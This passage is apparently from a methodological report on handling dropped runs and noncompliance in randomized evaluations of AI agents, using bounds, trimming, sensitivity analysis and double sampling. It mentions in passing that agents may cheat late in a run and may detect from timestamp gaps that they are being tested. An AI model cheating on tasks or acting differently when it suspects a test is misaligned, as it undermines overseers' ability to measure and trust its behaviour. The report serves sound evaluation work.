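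METR was more concerned about tasks that developers withheld from the study than about tasks they left unfinished. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. They did this before random assignment, so it did not make the two arms different, but it removed the tasks on which AI would probably have helped most. The estimated change in working time was −18% for developers who had taken part in an earlier study (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for new recruits (−15% to +9%). METR believes the true speed-up is likely to be larger.

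Each developer worked on several tasks, so an analyst can look for developers who often fail to finish under one condition and treat that tendency as a trait of the developer.

### Conditions under which the estimate stands

The estimate of −14.6 is most credible when random outages cause nearly all the drops, and the two types drop at different rates only because their runs differ in length. Suppose each turn carries a 1% risk of an outage, regardless of what the agent is doing. An agent that reads the policy finishes in 5 turns because it knows what to do. The same kind of agent takes 14 turns without the policy, and a never-taker takes 35 turns in either arm. The completion rates are then 95%, 87% and 70%, which match the rates in the assigned arm of the invented test and those that response exclusion implies for the control arm.

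Latent ignorability holds in this case because all runs of the same type in the same arm have the same length and so the same risk of dropping. Missing at random fails in the control arm because never-takers make up a larger share of the dropped runs than of the finished ones. The method therefore gives the right answer, but the simpler one does not. Huber describes a more general case in which latent ignorability holds, where being a complier shifts the outcome by a fixed amount and everything else that affects the outcome is noise unrelated to whether it is recorded.

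Evaluators can bring a real test closer to these conditions. Generous time limits remove most timeouts, as the maintainers of Terminal-Bench found when they allowed eight hours per task. Scoring refusals as outcomes keeps them out of the missing data. A log stored outside the agent's environment preserves the record of prohibited actions that cause a crash. The placebo tool described earlier, which returns an irrelevant document to control runs, would satisfy both exclusion assumptions by design, because never-takers would see the same text in both arms.

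The logs can also provide evidence about the remaining assumption. If outages are random, the risk of an outage per turn should be the same in both arms and should not rise after particular actions. Among finished runs of the same type, the unsafe rate should not increase with run length. The check on run length is possible for both types in the assigned arm, where uptake reveals the type, but not in a control arm without a placebo.

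Even in this favourable case, latent ignorability improves little on missing at random, which gives a complier effect of −13.3 points. The difference of 1.3 points is well within the sampling error. An evaluator who knows the risk per turn does not need latent ignorability. A run of 35 turns has a 70% chance of surviving, so each finished run of that length can count as 1/0.70, or about 1.4 runs, to make up for those that outages removed. Weighting every finished run this way recovers the unsafe rate in both arms, even if longer runs are more dangerous.

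## Bounds that do without latent ignorability

Weighting finished runs by their chance of finishing works only when the evaluators know that chance. If they cannot establish why runs dropped, they can find the range of effects compatible with the outcomes they have instead of estimating the missing ones. Statisticians call the ends of this range bounds. Its width depends on the assumptions the evaluators are willing to keep.

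### Worst-case bounds

If we assume that every dropped run in the invented test has an outcome, that outcome is either safe or unsafe. The policy looks best if all 150 dropped assigned runs would have been safe and all 200 dropped control runs unsafe. The unsafe rates are then 169/1,000 and 440/1,000, a difference of −27.1 points. The policy looks worst if all the dropped assigned runs would have been unsafe and all the dropped control runs safe. The rates are then 319/1,000 and 240/1,000, a difference of +7.9 points. The intention-to-treat effect therefore lies between −27.1 and +7.9 points, apart from sampling error.

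These worst-case bounds need random assignment but no assumption about why runs dropped. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2008) credits the economists Horowitz and Manski with the general framework for experiments.

The width follows from the earlier expression for the effect, −7.1 + 15p₁ − 20p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of dropped runs that were unsafe in the assigned and control arms. Each share can be anything from 0 to 1, so the assigned arm adds 15 points to the width and the control arm adds 20. For any yes-or-no outcome, the width is the sum of the two arms' missing shares, here 15% + 20% = 35 points. The outcomes of the finished runs affect only where the range lies.

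Evaluators can use logs to narrow the range if some runs were dropped for reasons unrelated to the agent's behavior. Suppose the logs show that 80 runs in each arm ended in random outages before the agent did anything. Evaluators can exclude these runs, because the other 920 in each arm are still a fair sample. That leaves 70 dropped runs in the assigned arm and 120 in the control arm, and the range shrinks to between −20.8 and −0.1 points. The whole range is then below zero, so knowing the cause of fewer than half the drops would be just enough to determine the direction of the effect, before allowing for chance.

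### Missing answers from a search agent

Xiao and Yu used worst-case bounds in their 2026 experiments on how search agents handle evidence. In one experiment, agents answered questions about fictional events. The first page of search results always held one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Xiao and Yu varied which came first to test whether agents adopted the wrong answer more often when its document was at the top.

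Claude Fable 5 returned nothing in 19.6% of its runs in this experiment, compared with 17.5% in an experiment on initial hypotheses and 2.2% in one on unproductive lines of search. Of the 200 questions on document order, 135 had a usable answer under both orders. Among those, putting the wrong document first raised adoption of the wrong answer by 9.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 16.7). An analyst who looked only at that interval would conclude that the order mattered.

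Xiao and Yu then calculated the lowest and highest possible effects by setting each missing outcome to zero or one. Forty answers (20%) were missing with the wrong document first and 34 (17%) with the right document first. The effect could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 points, a width of 37, so they treated Fable 5's result as descriptive only. For the experiment on initial hypotheses, the range was −30.0 to +17.0 points.

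The same method gave narrow bounds for models that nearly always answered. Claude Haiku 4.5 had three missing answers in the document-order experiment, and its range was +20.0 to +21.5 points. Xiao and Yu also repeated their significance tests on every possible way of filling in the gaps. All the effects they had detected in the other nine models remained significant. The one closest to losing significance was a small effect for GPT-5.6 Luna with three missing outcomes, where the least favourable way of filling them in gave p = 0.031 after adjustment for multiple tests.

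### Keeping compound exclusion

Evaluators who find the worst-case range too wide can restore some of the assumptions. If they keep compound exclusion and give up only latent ignorability, never-takers still cancel out of the comparison, including those whose runs dropped.

The remaining uncertainty concerns the dropped compliers, 30 in the assigned arm and 80 in the control arm. Without latent ignorability, each group could be entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Adding them to the 57 and 128 unsafe compliers that finished, out of 600 compliers in each arm, gives the two extremes:

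- If the 30 were safe and the 80 unsafe, the complier effect is 57/600 − 208/600 = −25.2 points.
- If the 30 were unsafe and the 80 safe, it is 87/600 − 128/600 = −6.8 points.

Compliers make up 60% of runs, so the intention-to-treat effect lies between −15.1 and −4.1 points.

Both ranges are entirely negative, which favours the policy. In this data set, the exclusion assumptions determine the sign of the effect, and latent ignorability only narrows the range to a point. An evaluator defending the claim that the policy helps should therefore put more effort into the never-takers than into the unrecorded behaviour of the dropped compliers.

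The range narrows only if outcome exclusion and response exclusion both hold. Suppose that assignment doesn't change never-takers' behaviour but causes 120 unsafe never-takers to drop that would have finished as control runs. The 240 recorded unsafe control runs would then include those 120 and another 112 never-takers, leaving only 8 unsafe compliers. If the dropped control runs were all safe and the dropped assigned compliers all unsafe, the intention-to-treat effect would be +7.9 points, the same as the worst case. Response exclusion alone doesn't narrow the range either, because it allows the policy to change the dropped never-takers' behaviour.

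Fairly small violations could overturn the conclusion. The range for the complier effect reaches zero if 41 of the 400 never-takers would finish as controls but drop out when assigned to the intervention, and all 41 would be unsafe. That would lower the never-takers' completion rate by about 10 percentage points. Singh's privacy instruction lowered one model's share of usable runs by more than that.

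The assumption about behaviour has more room for error. Mentioning a policy would have to lower the unsafe rate among finished never-takers by nearly 15 points before the range reached zero. If the reduction were 6.2 points, as it was for a prompt in *BAITBENCH*, the least favourable complier effect would still be −3.9 points. The placebo tool described earlier would make both arguments unnecessary.

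The arithmetic above applies only to the invented test, where control agents cannot reach the policy. The closest published work is *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020), which derives bounds for five settings that combine noncompliance with missing outcomes, where whether an outcome is missing may depend on its value. It also allows some records of uptake to be missing. Ruling out defiers tightens the bounds in only some of those settings.

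### Trimming bounds

Lee's method bounds the effect among runs that would finish under either assignment. It needs no compliance types and no assumption about never-takers, but it requires monotonicity of completion, which means that assignment may cause some runs to finish or cause some to drop, but not both. In the invented test, more assigned runs finished, so the assumption is that the policy may prevent some drops but never causes one.

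If so, all 800 finished control runs would also have finished with the policy, and their unsafe rate is 30.0%. The 850 finished assigned runs contain about 800 of the same kind, plus the 50 or so that the policy rescued. The evaluators consider the extremes for those 50:

1. The share of finished assigned runs to remove is (0.85 − 0.80)/0.85 = 5.9%, or 50 runs.
2. If all 50 were unsafe, removing them leaves 119 unsafe runs in 800, or 14.9%.
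3. If all 50 were safe, removing them leaves 169 unsafe runs in 800, or 21.1%.
4. Subtracting the control rate of 30.0% gives a range from −15.1 to −8.9 points.

The lower end is the same as that of the intention-to-treat range under compound exclusion, but this is a coincidence. The two ranges cover different runs and rely on different assumptions.

Lee proves that no valid method can give a narrower range from the same data and assumptions. Trimming bounds are usually much narrower than worst-case bounds because their width depends on the difference between the arms' completion rates rather than the sum of their missing shares. If the same proportion of runs finished in both arms, the range would be a single number, the complete-case difference. That number would be trustworthy only under monotonicity, because otherwise the intervention could rescue some runs and stop equally many others,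 leaving the completion rates equal.

The method gives no information about the effect on a fifth of the runs in the invented test. In every 1,000 runs, about 150 would drop under either assignment and 50 would finish only under the policy. As Mattei, Mealli and Pacini (2011) explain in *Identification of causal effects in the presence of nonignorable missing outcome values*, only runs that would finish under either assignment supply outcomes in both arms. They are therefore the only group whose effect can be learned from the data, "even if it may not be an interesting stratum per se".

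Lee applied the method to the Job Corps training programme. Four years after random assignment, wages were available for 61% of the people offered training and 57% of the control group. Worst-case bounds on the effect on log wages ran from −0.75 to +0.80, so they could not rule out a huge loss or a huge gain. Trimming 6.8% of the recorded wages in the training group gave bounds of −0.019 to +0.093, a range one-fourteenth as wide.

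Trimming is less informative when completion rates differ a lot. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, trimming removed 23.7% of the control group's results on one task and 29.3% on another. The effect on the first task's score stayed negative, between −7.01 and −3.34. On the second task, the point estimate was +0.77 and the bounds were −1.58 and +1.90. Monotonicity is also less clear-cut for the second task, according to the paper.

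### When a policy rescues some runs and stops others

A written policy could easily help some runs finish and prevent others from finishing. Its guidance might keep some agents from stalling, while the extra search pushes other runs past a time limit or triggers a provider's filter. The finished control runs would then include some that would not have finished under the policy, and evaluators would have to trim both arms.

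Zhang and Rubin derived bounds for this case. Lee points out that they are informative only if the two completion rates add up to more than 100%, as 85% and 80% do. The range depends on how many runs the policy stops:

| Runs the policy stops, per 1,000 | Runs that would finish either way | Range for their effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | −15.1 to −8.9 points |
| 50 | 750 | −22.8 to −2.8 points |
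| 100 | 700 | −31.6 to +4.1 points |
| 150 | 650 | −36.9 to +12.2 points |

The last row is the most extreme case possible, because only 150 assigned runs dropped. The range includes zero once the policy stops 71 runs per 1,000, almost half of the drops in the assigned arm. An evaluator who can show from the logs that the policy tool caused only a few drops can therefore still claim a benefit.

Monotonicity is also hard to defend when runs drop partly by chance. If random outages independently struck 15% of assigned runs and 20% of control runs, 12% of runs would finish as controls but drop if assigned, even though the policy didn't cause the outages. The trimming bounds can instead rest on the weaker assumption that, among runs alike in everything that affects both finishing and behaviour, assigned runs are at least as likely to finish as control runs. The same arithmetic then bounds an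 average effect that gives more weight to runs more likely to finish as controls.

The arithmetic still applies because it depends only on a limit that *Conformalized Lee Inference* (Lee, 2026; a different Lee) states in general form. In the invented test, this limit means that no kind of run can be more than 0.85/0.80, or about 1.06, times as common in the target group as among the finished assigned runs. The paper uses the limit to predict effects on individuals. For most of the people it examined in Job Corps, the predicted range included both a gain and a loss in wages, so a favourable average would not tell a developer which runs the policy helps.

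Monotonicity may have failed even in the original application, Job Corps. Semenova (2020), in *Better Lee Bounds*, shows that it fails there when applied to everyone at once, and replaces it with a condition that has to hold only among people with the same characteristics. In a test of agents, the policy might raise completion from 60% to 80% on long tasks and lower it from 100% to 90% on short ones. If half the tasks were long, the overall rates would be 80% in the control arm and 85% in the assigned arm, as in the invented test. Evaluators would trim the assigned arm on long tasks and the control arm on short ones. They can look for such reversals by repeating each task in both arms, as they can for systematic defiance.

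### Bounds for compliers and other extensions

A developer who cares about the effect of reading the policy wants bounds for compliers. Chen and Flores (2015), in *Bounds on Treatment Effects in the Presence of Sample Selection and Noncompliance*, derive them for trials where some people ignore their assignment and some outcomes are missing. They estimated that Job Corps raised wages by 5.7% to 13.9% among people who complied with their assignment and would have had a job either way. This required assumptions about monotonicity and about which groups have the higher average wage.

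The same idea works in the invented test if we assume compound exclusion and that the policy never makes a complier drop. The 570 finished assigned compliers then include 50 rescued runs. Removing 50 unsafe runs leaves 7 unsafe runs in 520, and removing 50 safe runs instead leaves 57. Under control, 128 in 520 are unsafe. The effect is therefore between −23.3 and −13.7 percentage points for compliers that would finish either way, which make up 52% of all runs. In *Sharp Bounds and Inference in Sample Selection Models with Treatment Endogeneity*, Dong and Heiler obtain tighter bounds for compliers than Chen and Flores do, and use machine learning to estimate them.

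Evaluators may want to compare several versions of a policy, such as a short, a medium and a long text. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (Lee and Liu, 2025) extends trimming to treatments with many levels. It assumes that anyone with a recorded outcome at the least favourable level would have one at every other level. If the fewest runs finished with the long text, this means that every run that finished with it would also have finished with the short and medium texts. Lee and Liu also offer a weaker condition based on two levels, which gives wider bounds. When they applied their method to hours of training in Job Corps, the effect on earnings was statistically significant only after they used background information to narrow the bounds.

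Trimming can also bound the wrong quantity. Kroft, Mourifié and Vayalinkal (2025), in *Horowitz-Manski-Lee Bounds with Multilayered Sample Selection*, note that training may change where people work as well as whether they work. Ninety weeks after assignment, the ordinary trimming bounds for Job Corps were 0.047 to 0.048, apparently clear evidence that training raised wages. After they separated out workers' moves to better-paying firms, the bounds on the effect within firms included zero. A closely similar problem arises in agent evaluations when software hands a run to an older model after a refusal. If a policy changes how often that happens, trimming bounds mix the policy's effect on behaviour with its effect on which model finishes the run.

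Time limits raise a related problem when the outcome is a duration, such as the time before an agent first breaks a rule. Blanco, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Bounds on Average and Quantile Treatment Effects on Duration Outcomes*, derive bounds that allow for noncompliance, selection into the group whose durations matter, and observation that ends early.

Mattei and colleagues suggest randomising something that affects whether an outcome is recorded but not the outcome itself, such as whether an interview takes place by phone or in person. Evaluators could randomise how many times the harness retries a failed request to the provider. They could then use the runs that finish only with more retries to learn something about a group that trimming ignores. Randomising a memory limit would not work, because agents with more memory adopt different strategies.

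### Sampling error around the bounds

All the ranges so far treat the observed counts as exact. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) distinguishes the ignorance that remains because data cannot determine an effect from the uncertainty due to a limited sample, and says that much of the work on bounds ignores sampling uncertainty. A reported interval has to allow for both this uncertainty and the ignorance that more data of the same kind would not remove.

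The simplest approach extends each end of the range by 1.96 standard errors, which gives an interval that should contain the whole range at least 95% of the time. Evaluators usually care about the effect itself, which is a single number in the range, so Lee recommends a narrower interval developed by Imbens and Manski. When the range is wide compared with the standard errors, the effect can be close to only one end, so sampling error can exclude it on only one side. Extending each end by about 1.645 standard errors is then enough for 95% coverage.

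For the invented test, if the runs are independent, the intervals are as follows:

| Assumptions beyond random assignment | Runs covered | Range (points) | 95% interval for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | −27.1 to +7.9 | −30.3 to +11.2 |
| Compound exclusion | All | −15.1 to −4.1 | −18.6 to −1.1 |
| Compound exclusion | Compliers | −25.2 to −6.8 | −30.7 to −1.8 |
| Policy never causes a drop | Would finish either way | −15.1 to −8.9 | −19.7 to −5.2 |
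| Compound exclusion; policy never makes a complier drop | Compliers that would finish either way | −23.3 to −13.7 | −30.5 to −8.2 |

Under compound exclusion, the intention-to-treat effect is still negative, but only by about a point. The trimming intervals also have to allow for uncertainty about how many runs to remove. The estimate is 50, but the completion rates differ by 5 points with a standard error of 1.7, so the right number could plausibly be from about 17 to 83. In Lee's analysis of Job Corps, this uncertainty was the largest source of error in the upper bound.

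If the completion rates were almost equal, chance could lead the analyst to trim the wrong arm. Lee therefore advises also reporting the untrimmed interval, and suggests combining the two intervals as a cautious option. Here the untrimmed interval, −14.3 to −6.0, lies inside the trimmed one.

Runs of the same task tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 runs of 50 tasks contain less information than 1,000 runs of different tasks. The loss is greatest if the evaluators assign whole tasks to the policy or to control. Suppose each arm has 50 tasks with 20 runs each, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large as it would be if the runs were independent, which more than doubles the standard errors. The interval for the intention-to-treat effect under compound exclusion would widen to −22.8 to +2.6 points and no longer exclude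 zero.

Assigning individual runs within each task, as the invented test could do, removes much of this problem because every task appears in both arms. But the policy may still work better on some tasks than on others, so evaluators who want to generalise to new tasks can resample whole tasks from their data with replacement, recompute both ends of the range, and repeat this many times. Xiao and Yu resampled whole questions this way for one of their comparisons.

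### Whether the ranges are too wide to use

Critics of bounds object that a range of −27.1 to +7.9 doesn't help a developer who has to decide whether to deploy a policy. Lee makes a similar complaint about worst-case bounds, whose extremes can be hard to believe. In the invented test, the effect reaches the upper end only if every dropped assigned run was unsafe and every dropped control run was safe.

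The width still correctly reflects the missing data, since the evaluators have no outcome for 15% of one arm and 20% of the other. Narrowing the range would require information or assumptions beyond the recorded outcomes. The confidence interval around the estimate of −14.6 points for compliers looks more useful only because it accounts for chance alone.

A range can also settle a decision even if it is wide. Lee calculated that if Job Corps taught nothing and merely delayed people's entry into work, it would lower log wages by about 0.058. The trimming bounds excluded that value, even after allowing for sampling error, but the worst-case bounds did not. Similarly, under compound exclusion, the intention-to-treat effect is a reduction in prohibited actions of at least 4.1 points, before allowing for sampling error. That settles the decision for a developer who would adopt an inexpensive policy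 for any reduction, but not for one who needs a 5-point reduction to justify the expense.

Losing fewer runs is a more effective way to narrow wide bounds than choosing stronger assumptions. If the finished runs had the same unsafe rates but only 9% of runs dropped in each arm, the worst-case range would be entirely negative. With sampling error included, the dropped share would have to be about 6%. Where runs have already dropped, evaluators can recover some of the missing outcomes. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) combines this approach with worst-case bounds.

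## Sensitivity analysis and re-running dropped runs

In the invented test, the point estimates depend on an explanation of why runs dropped, while the worst-case range of −27.1 to +7.9 points requires none. Most evaluators know something about why runs dropped, but not enough to settle on one explanation. They may doubt both that dropped runs resemble finished ones and that the effect lies at either extreme of the range. In a sensitivity analysis, they gradually vary an assumption to see how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion.

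### The tipping point

Let p₁ again be the share of the 150 dropped assigned runs that would have been unsafe, and p₀ the corresponding share of the 200 dropped control runs. The intention-to-treat effect, in percentage points, is −7.1 + 15p₁ − 20p₀. Setting this to zero gives the tipping point, at which the policy's apparent benefit disappears:

p₁ = 0.473 + 1.333p₀

If dropped control runs were unsafe 30% of the time, like the finished ones, p₁ would have to exceed 87% before the policy did harm. The confidence interval reaches zero sooner. Treating the runs as independent gives these values:

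| Unsafe share of dropped control runs | Unsafe share of dropped assigned runs at which the 95% interval reaches zero | Unsafe share of dropped assigned runs at which the effect is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 47% |
| 10% | 38% | 61% |
| 20% | 51% | 74% |
| 30% | 64% | 87% |
| 39.5% | 76% | 100% |

If more than 39.5% of the dropped control runs were unsafe, the effect is negative whatever the dropped assigned runs would have done.

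Evaluators can use the logs to judge whether a p₁ of 87% is believable. At that rate, 131 of the 150 dropped assigned runs would be unsafe. Of those 150 runs, 120 had not consulted the policy and 30 had. Even if all 120 were unsafe, 11 of the 30 would have to be unsafe too. That is 37%, whereas only 10% of the finished runs that consulted the policy were unsafe. Under either missing at random or latent ignorability, p₁ would be 34%.

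The upper rows of the table are harder to rule out. If control agents mostly stalled and assigned agents mostly crashed while doing something reckless, p₀ could be 10% and p₁ 61%. A mechanism common to both arms, such as a forbidden refund that crashes the simulated workplace, would raise both shares without creating such a gap. The evaluators therefore mainly need to find out whether runs dropped for different reasons in the two arms.

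*Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* notes that bounds may tighten if the outcome affects missingness in one direction only. Suppose that unsafe runs are at least as likely to drop as safe ones in each arm. Then p₁ is at least 19.9% and p₀ is at least 30%, and the range for the effect narrows from [−27.1, +7.9] to [−24.1, +1.9] points. Refusals logged as errors would break this assumption, because they remove safe runs.

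### Sensitivity parameters

The same approach works for the complier effect. Taylor and Zhou (2009), in *Relaxing Latent Ignorability in the ITT Analysis of Randomized Studies*, relax latent ignorability by adding sensitivity parameters, which the analyst chooses because they cannot be estimated from the data. These describe how each potential outcome relates to whether it would be recorded. They developed the method for trials with a yes-or-no outcome in which people in either arm may ignore their assignment, and illustrated it with a study that encouraged people to have a flu vaccine. They argue that if the conclusion holds over a range of logically possible values, the data have fewer interpretations and the conclusion is easier to defend.

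An odds ratio is a convenient parameter of this kind for the invented test. It compares the odds that a dropped complier would have been unsafe with the odds for a finished complier in the same arm. Latent ignorability sets the ratio to 1. With compound exclusion still in place, only the 30 dropped assigned compliers and the 80 or so dropped control compliers matter:

| Odds ratio, assigned | Odds ratio, control | Unsafe, dropped assigned compliers | Unsafe, dropped control compliers | Complier effect |
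|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 25% | −14.6 points |
| 2 | 2 | 18% | 40% | −16.2 points |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 5% | 14% | −13.4 points |
| 5 | 1/5 | 36% | 6% | −10.9 points |
| 1/5 | 5 | 2% | 62% | −20.0 points |

Doubling or halving the odds in both arms moves the estimate by less than 2 points. Fivefold differences in opposite directions move it by about 4 or 5 points. An evaluator who considers a fivefold difference the largest credible one can report −20.0 to −10.9 points instead of the full range of −25.2 to −6.8. Readers who disagree can substitute their own limit. All of these figures depend on compound exclusion, which varying the odds ratios does not test.

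A single number can also span the whole distance from a point estimate to the worst case. In *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, the political scientists Coppock, Gerber, Green and Kern assume that a fraction δ of the missing outcomes takes the most extreme value and that the rest average the same as the recorded ones. With δ = 0 the result is a point estimate, and with δ = 1 it is the worst-case range. Applied to the invented test, this gives a range for the intention-to-treat effect of

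−10.1 − 17.0δ to −10.1 + 18.0δ

The range reaches zero when δ is 0.56, and the 95% interval reaches zero when δ is about 0.38. The complete-case conclusion therefore holds unless about 38% or more of the dropped runs had the outcomes least favourable to the policy. δ is easy to report, but it is less useful than p₁ and p₀ to an evaluator who knows something about why each arm lost runs.

### Grading partial transcripts

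Many dropped runs leave a log of what the agent did before the run stopped. If the log shows a forbidden refund, the outcome is known, whatever the agent would have done next. The outcome is also known if the agent had closed the case and had no further chance to break a rule. The outcomes of the other dropped runs are unknown.

Suppose that graders sort the dropped runs in the invented test as follows:

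| Partial log | Assigned | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a prohibited action | 30 | 50 |
| No prohibited action, and no opportunity left | 60 | 70 |
| Undecided | 60 | 80 |

Now p₁ lies between 20% and 60%, and p₀ between 25% and 65%. The intention-to-treat effect is between −17.1 and −3.1 points. This range is 14 points wide instead of 35, and it requires no assumption about the undecided runs. Including sampling error, the interval is −20.4 to +0.2, which just includes zero.

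Evaluators could use finished runs to estimate how many of the undecided runs would have broken a rule. They could take the finished runs that were still clean at the turn where an undecided run stopped, and count how many later broke a rule. If 15% did, they might allow for anything from 5% to 45% among the undecided runs, since whatever stopped those runs may be related to the agent's behaviour. The effect would then lie between −12.4 and −6.8 points, or between −15.6 and −3.6 with sampling error. Scoring the undecided runs as safe because their logs are clean so far would be a mistake, since agents may cheat late, as in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*.

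Graders should not know which arm a transcript came from, and they should apply the same standard as for finished runs. Evaluators can check the graders' accuracy by cutting some finished transcripts short, mixing them with the dropped ones and comparing the graders' verdicts with the known outcomes.

### Retrying until a run finishes

The methods above use only data that evaluators already have. Evaluators can also collect more, most obviously by restarting each dropped run until it finishes. This fills every gap in the table, but with outcomes from new runs rather than from the dropped ones.

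Retrying a dropped run works when an outage stopped it before the agent acted, because the replacement comes from the same distribution as the original. It biases the estimate when the agent's behaviour ended the run. For example, suppose the agent would take a prohibited action in 40% of 1,000 control runs, and half of those unsafe runs crash the workplace while safe runs never do. Retrying until every run finishes would then give an expected rate of 25% instead of 40%.

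| | All runs, if nothing crashed | Finished at the first attempt | After retrying every dropped run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 400 | 200 | 250 |
| Safe | 600 | 600 | 750 |
| Unsafe rate | 40% | 25% | 25% |

The 200 dropped runs were all unsafe. A replacement counts only if it finishes, and a quarter of runs that finish are unsafe, so the replacements add 50 unsafe runs and 150 safe ones. The evaluators end up with 1,000 scores and no missing data, but the same bias as if they had deleted the crashed runs. If a policy halves the true rate to 20%, the same procedure gives 11.1% for the arm assigned to the policy, so the estimated effect is −13.9 percentage points instead of −20.

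In the invented test, if all tasks were alike and runs kept dropping for the same reasons, retrying the dropped runs would on average reproduce the complete-case estimate of −10.1 points. The confidence interval would narrow slightly, to between −13.9 and −6.4 points. Apparent uptake would rise from 60% to 67%, because runs that consult the policy finish more often. Dividing the effect by uptake would then use an inflated share of compliers.

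Even random outages can bias the estimate if they occur during a run. Suppose half of the runs last 10 turns and are unsafe 10% of the time, while the other half last 40 turns and are unsafe 50% of the time. The true rate is 30%. With a 1% risk of an outage per turn, retrying until each run finishes gives 27%, because a short replacement is more likely to finish than a long one. Retrying the same task avoids this bias if the task fixes the run's length, but not if length varies by chance within a task.

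Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, found this kind of selection in a study of agents that review code. A fault in their tools let a single call return an enormous result, in one case 11.3 million characters. If the result overflowed the model's context, the session ended in an error and the software tried again. If the second attempt happened to avoid that call, it finished normally. The team confirmed that four sessions had ended this way. It repaired the tools, then discarded and recollected the data for all 67 code changes reviewed with the faulty versions, although only 28 showed direct signs of the fault. Repeating only the failed sessions would have mixed results from two different sets of tools in the same analysis.

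### Resuming a run or raising its limits

To resume an interrupted run, the harness restores the conversation and the state of the simulated workplace from the last saved point, and the agent continues from there instead of starting a new run. This keeps any reckless actions the agent took early on, and avoids replacing a long run with a shorter one. The model may sample different tokens than it would have without the interruption, but this doesn't bias an average over runs, because the continuation comes from the same distribution.

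However, the restored state has to match the lost one. A saved conversation is little use if the customer's file has changed or a login has expired, and an agent might infer from a gap in the timestamps that it is being tested. Resuming also doesn't fix whatever made the run fail. A run that exceeded its memory limit will probably exceed it again, and a provider's filter will probably block the same request again.

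Evaluators can instead raise the limits until few runs reach them, as the maintainers of Terminal-Bench did. Anthropic's resource experiment found that agents with more memory adopt different strategies, so the new runs measure the policy's effect under generous limits, not the original ones. That effect may well be more useful to know. But evaluators should then repeat every run in both arms. If they repeat only the dropped runs, the arm that lost more runs under the old limits will contain more runs under the new ones.

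### Following up a random sample

Careful recovery takes time because an engineer may have to rebuild a damaged disk image, or two people may have to read a transcript of several hundred pages. Evaluators who cannot recover 350 dropped runs this way can recover a random sample of them, a design called double sampling. Survey researchers developed it in the 1940s for people who did not return a mailed questionnaire. Interviewers visited a random sample of these people, whose answers represented everyone who had not replied.

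The follow-up can use existing records instead of a new measurement. For patients whose outcome is missing from a medical database, *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) suggests reading the charts by hand or processing their text with software. The equivalent for an AI agent's dropped run is grading its saved log.

The original design assumed that the follow-up would succeed every time. Coppock and colleagues drop that assumption and apply worst-case bounds to the cases that remain missing. Suppose the evaluators of the written policy draw 50 dropped runs at random from each arm and establish the outcome of 45 in each:

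1. In the assigned arm, 15 of the 45 were unsafe. Counting the other five as all safe or all unsafe puts p₁ between 30% and 40%.
2. In the control arm, 18 of the 45 were unsafe, so p₀ is between 36% and 46%.
3. The intention-to-treat effect is therefore between −11.8 and −8.3 points.

The follow-up failed for a tenth of the sample, so the range is a tenth as wide as the worst-case range. Sampling error now matters more, because the 50 runs sampled in each arm represent 150 dropped runs in one arm and 200 in the other. Including sampling error gives an interval of about −15.9 to −4.2 points, compared with −30.3 to +11.2 before the follow-up. Investigating 100 dropped runs would establish the direction of the effect without assuming that dropped runs resemble finished ones.

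Coppock and colleagues tried the design in an online experiment with 1,980 people. One group read that American voters were sharply divided, and the other read that voters were looking for common ground. Ten days later, 536 people did not complete a survey about how polarised they thought the public was. The team picked 50 of them at random from each group and raised the payment from $1 to $4, and 72 of the 100 responded. On a scale from 0 to 6, the range for the effect shrank from [−1.54, +1.71] to [−0.34, +0.57], which still included zero but ruled out a large effect in either direction.

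The method requires the follow-up to find the same outcome that the first attempt would have recorded, which Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. A larger payment or the passage of time could change people's answers. In a test of agents, the assumption fails if the follow-up uses a stricter grader or a newer version of the model. It also fails if the follow-up restarts runs that were dropped because the agents' behaviour ended them. Grading saved logs and resuming from a saved state come closer to meeting the assumption.

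### Recovery in a study of self-built software

Jens Lehmann and Sahar Vahdati kept unusually detailed records of their extra attempts in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, a 2026 study in which models revised the software that runs them. The study had 27 lineages, each consisting of an initial program and two revisions. Each of the 81 programs played 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles scored from 0 to 100. Of the resulting 2,025 evaluations, 63 needed more than one attempt.

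Of the 105 extra attempts, 49 were the provider faults mentioned earlier, 42 of them the same gateway error. Validation checks blocked another 11, in some cases because a replay of the saved responses or moves no longer matched the original. The remaining 45 are unexplained, and each stopped with a request to the model unanswered. A provider outage could explain that, but so could a model that was still reasoning when the connection closed.

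The software resumed an interrupted game when it had a compatible record, and otherwise could start afresh. Seventeen of the scores in the analysis came from fresh starts. A fresh start could give a very different score from the one that was lost, because scores varied widely between repeats. When Lehmann and Vahdati played the same 20 games ten times with one unchanged program, the median game's score had a standard deviation of 18.8 points. They did not choose the better of two completed attempts, since each evaluation had only one clean attempt. If a model-written program exited with an error, they counted that as part of the result and did not retry.

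The main result was an average gain of 2.80 points (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35) from the initial program to the second revision, measured on 20 games that the models had not practised on. Fresh starts and unexplained stops affected more scores for the final programs (26) than for the initial ones (10).

| Treatment of the affected scores | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Kept as recorded | 2.80 points |
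| Affected games removed from both versions | 2.56 points |
| All seven affected lineages removed | 1.02 points |
| Any score from 0 to 100 allowed | −0.21 to 6.46 points |

Removing the seven lineages entirely cut the estimated gain by almost two thirds because all of them had improved, so it isn't necessarily the most cautious choice. Better programs may have kept the models playing for longer and so exposed them to more failures, though nobody tested this. Each version had 540 scores, so the 36 unknown scores in the last row are enough to produce a range 6.7 points wide, more than twice the estimated gain.

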